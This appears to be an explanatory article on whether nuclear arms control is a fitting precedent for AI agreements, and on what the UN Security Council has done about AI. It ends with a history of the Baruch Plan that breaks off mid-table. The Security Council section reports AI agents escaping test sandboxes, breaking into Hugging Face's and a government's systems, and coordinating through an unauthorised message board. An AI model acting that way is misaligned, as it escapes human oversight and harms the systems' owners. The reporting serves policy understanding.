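# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for great-power agreements on AI, and the role of the UN Security Council

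## What is being compared when AI is likened to nuclear weapons?

Nuclear arms control is the set of treaties, inspections and informal understandings through which states, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), have tried to limit nuclear weapons and avoid their use. It includes agreements between the two superpowers on their own arsenals, a worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear activity. Several prominent people now want something similar for artificial intelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a counterpart to the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the commission that regulates American nuclear plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Demis Hassabis,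 who runs Google DeepMind, also pointed to the IAEA when an interviewer asked about Robert Oppenheimer and the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) opens with that exchange and rejects the comparison.

These proposals compare different things. An agency that checks foreign governments' uranium has little in common with a national regulator that licenses nuclear power stations, and neither has much to do with the deterrence that kept the superpowers from attacking each other. "AI" can likewise mean a chatbot, the chips that run it, or a targeting system in a drone. Much of the disagreement over the comparison arises because people have different pairs in mind.

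### Terms

Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit, or be open about, weapons or their use, without ending the rivalry. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, defines it broadly, covering everything from research on a weapon to its use in war, and notes that restraint has sometimes worked without a binding text. Non-proliferation has a narrower aim, to prevent more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous technology. Its main instrument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968. A treaty that caps the number of missiles assumes that both sides already have them, while the NPT applies earlier, when a country might first acquire the technology.

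Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Safeguards, one form of verification, are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting the weapons themselves.

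On the AI side, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The exact boundary is disputed, and anyone drafting a treaty would have to settle it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no numerical threshold and a boundary that moves as the technology advances. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines it as the largest models yet, measured by computation, that may also threaten national security. Regulators who used computation set the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. People worry about capability, but developers often discover it only once a model exists, whereas they can estimate the amount of computation before they start.

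Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses "open-weight" only for models whose weights anyone can download, and distinguishes them from fully open models, whose developers also release the training data and methods. Copying weights costs almost nothing, which is the biggest problem for anyone comparing them to uranium.

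The UN Security Council is relevant because the UN Charter gives it primary responsibility for international peace and security. Under the United Nations' *Chapter V*, member states must carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council is responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, or the P5) and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any P5 member can veto it by voting against. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if nine other members support it, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

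### The nuclear record in brief

Nuclear arms control began with a proposal far more ambitious than anything that followed. In early 1946 a board of advisers to the American government, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, recommended an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important activities in atomic energy. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office, describes the plan as relying less on inspectors than on the authority itself owning and controlling the materials and plants from which a bomb could come. Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations. The later dates below follow the chronology by Masters and Baumgartner in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*.

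| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the UN |
| 1957 | Governments establish the IAEA in Vienna |
| 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis: a thirteen-day standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| 1963 | Washington and Moscow set up a hotline; with London they ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 1968 | The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States sign the NPT |
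| 1972 | SALT I caps the superpowers' missile launchers for five years; the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricts missile defences |
| 1987 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolishes a whole class of ground-launched missiles |
| 2010 | New START lowers the ceilings on long-range American and Russian weapons |
| February 2026 | New START expires with no successor |

Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech and the test ban, and another nine before the superpowers accepted any ceiling on their own missiles. The NPT has 190 parties, but the bilateral treaties in the table have all ended. SALT I was temporary, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*), expired on 5 February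 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), no binding limit then remained on either arsenal and nobody was negotiating a new one. So people are recommending the nuclear model for AI when the part of it that restrained the great powers themselves has lapsed. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) had already remarked on this oddity.

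### What scholars do with the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of the academic literature. Hatz searched two large indexes of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nonproliferation", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", and then checked the reference lists for more. The 43 works included are all mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging substantively with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only proposed extending existing law to particular AI weapons.

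Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, particularly from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some tried to slow its development. The second is strategy between rival powers. Hatz finds broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy, though this conclusion does not cover its military applications. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is often the model and verification is the main concern. The fourth and newest is how nuclear regulators, liability law and incident reporting within countries might serve as models for governing AI companies.

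Very little of this work proposes to copy a nuclear institution wholesale. Hatz's central finding is that authors use the comparison for other purposes:

- As a vocabulary. Cold War theorists worked out ideas of deterrence, stability and arms racing with some care, and AI strategists borrow them. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project.
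- As a source of warnings. Toby Ord, a philosopher, examined how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb. Ord concluded that an AI developer should not put off safety work until the last moment in the hope of a secure lead, since the key ideas would leak.
- As a licence for ambition. If governments in 1946 could seriously discuss handing atomic energy to an international body, then an international monopoly over AI chips is at least a permissible topic.

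Hatz argues that none of these requires the two technologies to be closely alike, so critics who list the differences miss much of the comparison's purpose. The critics' lists are fairly consistent. The table below collects points that recur in the literature Hatz surveyed, except for the last row, which comes from the essay in AI Frontiers.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | Usually named as |
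|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | Global catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Similarity |
| Dual use | Power stations and bombs | Civilian tools and weapons | Similarity |
| Origin | Scientific breakthrough | Scientific breakthrough | Similarity |
| Strategic weight | US–Soviet rivalry | US–China rivalry | Similarity |
| Physical form | Scarce, tangible material | Software, running on tangible chips | Difference |
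| Range of uses | Narrow | Across the economy | Difference |
| Who builds it | Governments, at first | Mostly private companies | Difference |
| Pace of change | Slower | Very fast and hard to predict | Difference |
| Checking compliance | Hard, with a long record of practice | Harder, with little practice | Difference |
| Shared sense of danger | Strong after Hiroshima | Disputed | Difference |
| Strategic value | All or nothing: a state has the bomb or lacks it | A matter of degree | Difference |

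The similarities are mostly in the stakes, which are the reasons to want control. Apart from the row on the sense of danger, the differences mostly concern the means of control and affect whether it would work. Two people can agree on every row and still disagree about the analogy, because one may be asking how serious AI is and the other what to do about it.

### Which uses survive the differences

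Hatz's claim holds up best when the comparison is used to justify ambitious proposals, which requires hardly any likeness between AI and nuclear weapons. This use also offers the least, because the fact that statesmen once discussed a radical plan shows only that such plans can get a hearing in a crisis, and the 1946 plan failed. Hatz seems to have weakened the point slightly before publication. In the manuscript's abstract, Hatz credits the comparison with "legitimizing" radical proposals, but the published chapter, *The nuclear analogy in AI governance research* (Hatz, 2026), uses the word "exploring" instead.

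Warnings are more complicated, because some depend on a similarity between the two cases and others on a difference. Ord's lesson about spies applies only if AI laboratories leak much as Los Alamos did, which is a similarity between organisations rather than technologies. The same is true of the usual lesson of the Baruch Plan, that a rival will refuse a scheme that seems to lock in the other side's lead. It hardly matters whether the secret is a reactor design or a set of model weights. Other warnings, of the form "this worked for uranium and will not work for software", depend on a difference between the technologies. Hatz is right that such findings are worth having, but they are findings about AI, and the nuclear case serves only as a contrast.

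People also apply nuclear terms to AI despite large differences between the technologies, and these terms can mislead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adopts nuclear arms control as its main frame partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, and it accepts some loss of precision in exchange for clarity. "Proliferation" suggests that an actor either has a technology or does not, which suits a bomb but fits poorly with AI, whose value rises by degrees. "Arms race" is a worse term. Scholars mostly reject it for AI as a whole, but McNamara observes that great-power leaders use it freely, and argues that it feeds the competition it describes and pushes them towards less safe practices.

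The remaining use of the comparison is as a template, when someone proposes to build an IAEA or an NPT for AI. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons seriously weaken this use, and Hatz's defence does little to rescue it. Most of the works in the review that consider an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and several conclude that nobody should replicate any single existing institution. But Guterres, Altman and Hassabis all invoked an institution as a model. The defence therefore applies better to what scholars do with the comparison than to what most people hear when a public figure makes it. The review's inclusion criteria also bias the sample slightly, since an author who thought the nuclear record useless for AI would be unlikely to write a study drawing lessons from it. The review also covers only work in English, so it may well miss how Chinese and Russian writers see the comparison,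 which is a limitation when the question is about agreements with China and Russia.

Nuclear arms control could still serve as a template for AI if the two technologies are alike in the feature the institution relies on. IAEA safeguards work by accounting for nuclear material, so an AI version needs something scarce and countable to track. Belfield proposes chips. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, and many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export-control list. The essay in AI Frontiers counters that chips are not equivalent to plutonium, because smugglers already move them, competitors will in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Belfield grants that the case for tracking chips would weaken if returns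 to scale failed, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

Others use the nuclear comparison more selectively. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues borrow only the idea of controlling a physical input, and acknowledge that chips emit no detectable radiation and that released model weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Lamberth and Scharre think that trying to contain AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, but that states might still restrict particular military uses.

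Even if AI and nuclear weapons were a good technical match, governments would still have to agree to similar controls. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* points out that the non-proliferation regime was made up of the instruments states were willing to accept, while those with fewer loopholes were abandoned. The IAEA was a compromise among the governments of the 1950s, and copying it would require today's governments to want the same compromise.

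## What has the Security Council said and done about AI?

Members of the Security Council have given speeches about AI at repeated meetings since 2023, but as of early December 2026 the Council appears to have adopted no resolution or presidential statement devoted to the subject. The Council's president reads out a presidential statement in the name of all fifteen members, so all of them must agree to it. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president usually chooses a theme for a prominent meeting. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each chose AI. A president can do this without winning a vote on substance, so the Council can meet on AI even when a permanent member thinks it should not discuss the topic.

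### The meetings of 2023 to 2025

Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Cleverly, then foreign secretary, called the meeting historic and expected immense gains from the technology in his speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. China compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse", while the United States worried that governments would use it for censorship and repression, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. That December, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a discussion of AI and hate speech under the "Arria formula", which lets members meet informally without convening the Council. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists this discussion separately from the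 formal meetings.

The United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024 as the main event of its presidency, and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired it. According to *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI. He also objected to "discriminatory barriers", probably meaning American restrictions on chip exports.

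South Korea's meeting on 24 September 2025 was larger. It was an open debate, in which countries outside the Council can also speak, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. South Korea wanted members to reflect on the benefits and risks, to compare their national approaches, and to consider what role the Council itself might play, according to the description that accompanies the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a transcript of the debate. Guterres set out four priorities:

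- human control over every use of force, with a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without it, and human decisions on any use of nuclear weapons;
- coherent global rules covering AI systems from design to retirement, including legal reviews of military uses;
- protection against AI-generated deception during conflicts;
- help for poorer countries to obtain computing power, training and AI tools.

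Most of this agenda concerned armies and access to the technology, and little of it concerned frontier AI. The speaker who focused on frontier AI was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired an international report on AI safety. He told the Council that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions. Some national leaders wanted the Council to act. Poland's president said the Council could take the lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict, according to the UN's summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*.

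Two permanent members, the United States and Russia, resisted. The American representative said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endangered progress. The US administration that had showcased AI nine months earlier was no longer in office. Russia objected to the venue. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called discussion in the Council premature, arguing that Western states were over-represented there and might impose their own approach on everyone else. TASS, Russia's state news agency, reports in *Гонка ИИ может нести экзистенциальный риск для человечества* that he preferred specialised UN groups on information security and autonomous weapons, which are open to more countries.

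The Council issued no text afterward. Four of its fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, made a joint statement on 31 December 2025, but they spoke only for themselves, and France was the only permanent member among them. The next discussion on record was an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

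By then the subject had changed to the risk of losing control of AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June.

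France, which held the presidency, convened the Council during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why he had called it. He argued that the summer's incidents had shown models acting outside the limits their designers had set, and that this made them a real threat. He thought it naive to suppose that governments knew of every incident.

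France also made the more conventional argument that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This argument is easier to make in the Council, which is used to dealing with weapons that terrorists or hostile states might acquire. By contrast, an AI agent that escapes from a company's test has no government behind it, and perhaps nobody wanted the result.

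Four outside speakers briefed the ministers. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had reported beforehand that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot would also take part (*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Neither company is among the speakers in the report from New York by China's official news agency, Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The only companies that spoke were therefore American or, as Barrot described Hugging Face, Franco-American.

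Bengio asked for the most, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the threats, and argued that no person, company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and later that it was safe to release. He also wanted licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a common definition of an AI incident with a shared reporting system. Companies had said they would slow down if competition allowed it. Bengio told ministers that the companies could slow down despite competition, but that nobody should count on them to do so.

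Altman largely agreed with Bengio about the dangers but proposed lighter controls. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, also reports that Altman called for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. Altman said a company should not train a model without a strong case that the model will stay under human control. The company would presumably make that case itself, and the reports of his remarks do not mention a licensing authority that could reject it.

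Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke by video and made more diplomatic proposals. They included an international ban on making biological weapons with AI, shared standards for testing models, better methods of evaluation and verification, and a system for reporting serious incidents across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also told members that the matter belonged before them because the risks were too grave to leave to ministries of economics or telecommunications, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required.

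Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a different conclusion from the attack on his company. He thought the greatest danger was the unequal distribution of AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and powerful states and the rest. He said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Delangue asked for more transparency from the industry and argued for open models, which is close to the opposite of non-proliferation. One incident is weak evidence for a general rule about attack and defence, but it was the only recent case before the Council in which the victim could describe what had helped.

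Bengio, Altman and Amodei overlapped most clearly on incident reporting, which may be the easiest of their requests to meet because it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. The United States and China disagreed about almost everything else in the chamber, but they agreed that same week to set up their own channel for serious AI incidents.

### Where the permanent members stood

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and said the rapid advance of AI was no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structures", dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. The Trump administration was willing to talk, he said, but talks "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and the Council to confine itself to sharing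 good practice. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told members. He has a point, because few governments could judge a frontier model without help from the company that built it. But his point also supports the independent testing that the briefers had asked for. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" of control, and that it would keep its lead over China.

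China took the opposite position on institutions. Fu Cong wanted the world to form a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards, better regulation and arrangements for emergencies, according to the Russian technology news site CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that on military AI he asked states to avoid miscalculation and an arms race and to keep the final decision in human hands. But much of his speech was about access to AI. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, and he promoted open-source development. China supports global governance partly as a remedy for American restrictions on what it can buy, so a system it backed would be unlikely to resemble the NPT, in which a few states keep a technology and the others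 renounce it.

Russia accepted the need for human control of AI but wanted each state to decide for itself what that control should be. According to 尚 and 谭, its deputy representative said that any international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. This put Russia closer to the American position than to the Chinese one on who should write the rules. Its insistence on talks between governments contrasted with the meeting itself, where company heads were among the main speakers.

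Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, based his speech on AI companies' own warnings. Their executives had told governments that the companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and Miliband said "they are right". In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain called for rigorous testing of frontier models with a system of assurance around their development, enough access for governments to see what companies are doing, and stronger defences for the cases that testing misses. Miliband hoped for "a single set of global principles and standards". He named the G20 group of major economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, as a venue for pursuing it, but did not propose a Council resolution.

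Of the five permanent members, France most strongly supported international regulation of AI. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI capabilities must keep pace with the human ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Afterwards he described the meeting as the first stage of a slow but irreversible international effort to regulate AI.

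Among the permanent members, France, Britain and China all want some international framework, though each wants a different one. The United States wants none, and Russia would accept only what every government agrees to. This is not the usual split between the three Western powers and the other two. A resolution creating an international regulator could pass only if the United States voted for it or abstained, and Kratsios gave no sign that his government would do either. Elected members had other complaints. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to developing countries receiving standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

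### How speakers used the nuclear precedent

Speakers at the 2025 and 2026 meetings often reached for nuclear history, but they took different things from it.

| Speaker | What the speaker invoked | The point for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres, 2025 | Nuclear arms control, alongside aviation safety | States can agree on rules and build institutions for a destabilising technology |
| Bengio, 2025 | Checks on nuclear agreements | Countries that distrust each other need technical means of verification |
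| Lee, 2025 | The UN's concern with nuclear weapons at its founding | The UN has faced the arrival of a dangerous technology before |
| Mitsotakis, prime minister of Greece, 2025 | The Council's response to nuclear weapons | The Council should now govern the age of AI |
| Polyanskiy, 2025 | The arms race | A race in AI without matching safety work could threaten human existence |
| Bengio, 2026 | Licensing of nuclear energy | Frontier developers should need a licence |
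| Barrot, 2026 | The start of the atomic age | International regulation can secure the benefits and avoid the worst |

Lee told the Council that managing the emerging nuclear threat was the UN's "central concern at its founding", as quoted by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. That is true of the UN's first year of work but not of its design. Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and nearly all of them knew nothing about the bomb. Nobody drafted the Council's powers with such a technology in mind. Atomic energy became the subject of the General Assembly's first resolution the following January. Mitsotakis gave the Council too much credit, because Washington and Moscow negotiated the ceilings on the largest nuclear arsenals outside it.

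Bengio's two comparisons are more precise and point to different institutions. In 2025 he was referring to arms control between states, where each side needs evidence about the other. In 2026 he cited the licensing of nuclear energy, medicines and aircraft. Licensing is a model for supervising companies, and a government can start on it at home without waiting for a rival. Barrot's comparison, which was about using a technology fully while preventing the worst, is closest to the IAEA's original purpose. None of the speakers in the table cited SALT or New START, although an agreement to slow frontier AI would require mutual limits of that kind.

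### What a debate without a vote can achieve

The September 2026 meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to the Polish radio station RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. In October the Council debated emerging technologies and maritime security, and on 24 November, under Latvia's presidency, it held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of technological change. Russia's ambassador argued in that debate that no form of AI could replace people in building trust between the parties to a conflict, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. Fu asked that the UN be the main channel for governing technology, and warned against stretching the concept of national security or putting up technological barriers, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين*. Neither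 speech addressed the safety of frontier models, which was the sole subject of the September meeting.

The case for such meetings is that repetition can slowly produce law. Customary international law binds states without a treaty when they act consistently and do so because they believe the law requires it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that Council debates contribute to this by spreading phrases such as "meaningful human control", which recur in Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports. Over time some positions become harder to defend, and a later treaty can borrow the wording.

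The argument that debates can help build a norm is plausible for human control over weapons, which China, Russia and Guterres have all endorsed in some form. It is much weaker for frontier AI, because there is hardly any consistent practice and the state with the leading companies has used the same meetings to put its refusal on record, which can serve as evidence that no norm exists.

Council debates also lead speakers to make public promises. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that their companies would slow down when safety required it, and critics can now quote those words back to them. But the Council cannot check whether either company has kept its promise, because it cannot see internal test results or send inspectors. Nor does a speech oblige a developer, or the government that regulates it, to do anything.

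The centre's paper traces the Council's difficulty to gaps in its working methods:

- Members have no regular access to technical expertise on AI.
- They do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- Their existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
- They have not worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace, the finding that opens the way to the Council's coercive powers.
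- They lag behind the rest of the UN in using AI for their own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

It recommends adapting existing tools, for example through regular briefings, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body or agenda item. It also predicts that they will resist regulation of the military AI they are developing themselves. Regular briefings would have been useful before September 2026, when the Council learned about the Hugging Face attack largely from the companies that had caused or suffered it.

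The General Assembly has done more, because it decides by majority and no state has a veto. In August 2025 it created an annual global dialogue on AI governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs. Guterres said the panel's job was to provide timely, science-based assessments. Shortly before the Council met in September 2026, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, describing how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The panel concluded that the episode gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such agents under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The panel gives the UN analysis that is independent of the companies, but unlike the IAEA it has no inspectors. In his address to the Assembly that month, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new risks, cooperate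 on testing, and work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports.

Governments have become more interested in AI. In the Assembly's 2026 General Debate, the annual round in which each country speaks on whatever it likes, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The count includes Trump's speech rejecting global control, so it measures attention, not agreement. In November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and sent it to the full Assembly for December. Western states objected mainly to its language on sharing technology and preventing monopolies, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution expressly excludes military uses of AI and no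 country could veto it, yet fewer than half of the countries taking part voted in favour.

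## Why did the first plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

The American plan of 1946 would have required the United States to give up its atomic bombs and the Soviet Union to give up its chance of building any, but neither government would go first. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb, which may have doomed the plan whatever its terms. People still discuss the plan because the only government with atomic bombs officially offered to give them up, on conditions.

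### Ownership in place of inspection

Five consultants wrote the original version of the plan in about seven weeks. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. They answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so their work is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They first tried to design a system in which states would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they complied. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why they gave this up.

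Making fuel for a power station takes mostly the same steps as making it for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question the staff as well as read the meters. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job, and they expected Americans to be as annoyed as anyone by foreigners prying into their mines and factories. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and might not recognise a new type of plant.

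The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants, and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the authority would have the right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and some power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would have treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would have to come from the authority's own reactors.

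This arrangement would have changed what inspectors looked for. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where the ore goes. If only the authority may mine it, then for countries "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal", and inspectors can raise the alarm as soon as they find one unauthorised mine. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron could have served as well.

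The plan also relied on other countries having time to respond to a violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, and a government that seized the one on its soil would still need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) recounts an example from one member of the group. The ruler of an imaginary "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw out the authority's staff. While his scientists work on a bomb, the other members go to war with conventional weapons and make the plant their first target. Acheson and Lilienthal accepted that the plan could do no more than give warning.

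### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran adviser to presidents, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch wanted the plan to punish violations as well as warn of them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He also said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. Baruch saw no time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

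Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding punishments, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Wu notes that Baruch's demand to remove the veto over punishments also reversed American policy. When governments negotiated the UN Charter, the United States had insisted on the veto because it would not let others send American forces into a war without its consent. Baruch had originally hoped to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes refused. Wu suspects that Baruch made the atomic plan stricter partly to compensate.

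Baruch also specified the order of events, which the consultants had left open. They had reluctantly added a section on the transition after General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and others on Acheson's committee asked where the United States would stand if somebody cheated halfway. In that section, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants say that some steps have to come early, above all control of raw materials, but that many timetables would work equally well. They wrote that the choice among them "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the plan, and left it to the negotiators. Acheson's covering letter also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs. Under Baruch's version, the United States would stop production and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was in effective operation, with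 punishments in place. He did not say how anyone would decide that the controls were good enough.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the order of steps

Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and controls later. His text, catalogued by the UN as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. Each state would also pass laws to punish offenders. A committee would then study how to ensure compliance. At a meeting in July, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed and pointed out that the major powers had kept researching gas and germ warfare after thirty countries signed a protocol against their use in 1925, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's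 Proposal*. Gromyko maintained in a private session that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

The table shows the two proposed sequences of steps. The American sequence combines the consultants' stages with Baruch's conditions. The last column is an inference from the proposed terms.

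| Step | Who gives up what | Who is exposed if the other side stops here |
|---|---|---|
| American order: talks | The United States reveals some theory | The United States, slightly: a capable rival might save up to a year |
| American order: the authority takes control of raw materials | All states give up their uranium and admit foreign surveyors; the United States keeps its bombs and may make more | The Soviet Union |
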